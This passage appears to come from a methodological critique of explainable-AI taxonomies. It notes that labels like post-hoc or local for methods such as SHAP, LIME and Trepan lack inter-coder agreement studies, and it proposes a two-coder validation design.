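Zhong assigned all the roles alone, in one pass, to three deliberately chosen methods, and acknowledges that the paper reports no agreement statistic or user study. Someone else following the same rules might have split CBM-zero differently or put the circuit where the table has it. The detailed records increase this risk because people could disagree about each operation, dependency and assumption.

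The other schemes have the same weakness. No published study appears to compare the labels people assign when they independently classify the same explanation methods with any of these taxonomies. The nearest figures come from other tasks, in which Nauta and colleagues' two reviewers decided which papers to include and Obaidi and colleagues' raters sorted what app users wanted explained.

Published classifications mostly agree on the stage and scope of well-known methods. Innani and colleagues and Schwalbe and Finzel both call SHAP post-hoc, and *Beyond Technocratic XAI* and Schwalbe and Finzel both call LIME and Integrated Gradients local. The classifications agree much less on how a method works or what type of explanation it returns. Even the agreement may make the schemes look more reliable than they are, because taxonomists read each other's surveys and can copy a label without checking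 it.

A proper test, according to Zhong, would require researchers to fix the rules in advance, choose unfamiliar methods by a stated procedure, have at least two people code them independently, and report the agreement for each role and any unresolved cases. The same design would work for the older taxonomies and would need only coders and published papers. It should include methods like influence functions as well as ones that are easy to classify, like SHAP, or the results will overstate agreement. The coders would also need a written rule for cases like Trepan, whose applicability Guidotti and his co-authors labelled differently in 2018 and 2021.
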